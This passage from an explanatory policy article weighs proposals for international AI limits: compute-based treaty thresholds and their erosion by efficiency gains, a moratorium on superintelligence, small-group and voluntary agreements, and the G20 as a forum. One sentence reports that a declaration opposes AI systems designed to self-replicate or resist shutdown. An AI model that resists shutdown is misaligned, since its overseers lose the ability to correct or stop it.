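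Better training methods would weaken this protection quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^23 a year later. The same 16 chips could then train it in five months. The institute's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, though inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

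The proposed limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, and it would stop the training of new leading models. Heim and Koessler had argued that compute is too crude a measure to serve as more than an initial filter. Treaty supporters would use it to set an outright ban because they think the possible harm is extreme and irreversible, and that a better measure may come too late. Someone who considers such a catastrophe very unlikely will mainly see the ban's drawbacks, including the loss of medical and scientific benefits from models that are never built.

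### A moratorium, or smaller and looser agreements

Other campaigners want a moratorium defined by its purpose. A declaration promoted as *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It also opposes systems designed to replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

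This avoids a compute figure that would soon become outdated. But a developer has to know before training whether its next model would count as superintelligence, and the declaration doesn't provide a test. Governments would also have to decide how much agreement among scientists counts as consensus. A moratorium would therefore need one threshold for when it begins and another for when it ends, and setting them would raise the same difficulties as other AI risk thresholds.

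The case for small groups is that they can act without waiting for the United States and China. A few governments could agree on the same tests, share incident reports and, as Macron proposed, make access to their markets depend on meeting common standards. That would give them some influence over American companies even if the United States never joins. They would have much less influence over a model that a company uses only internally, or over a company willing to give up those markets.

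Voluntary texts have a similar advantage because companies can join them without their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Paris Call although the United States did not, and a treaty between states would not have covered them until the United States ratified it. But limits matter most when a competitor pulls ahead, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise at that point.

Small groups and voluntary texts are the more realistic way to get common tests and comparable reports soon. They can't assure the two leading powers that neither will gain by exceeding a limit, which is the purpose of a treaty. Work on common tests could still help with a treaty, because one based on capabilities would need test methods that both sides had already tried and accepted.

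The G20, a forum of major economies, may offer a way to bring the United States and China into the discussion. Both are members, as are the other four major absentees from the September call. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a threshold it disliked. Most of the world's poorer countries have no seat of their own and would have to rely on the African Union or other members to press for access.
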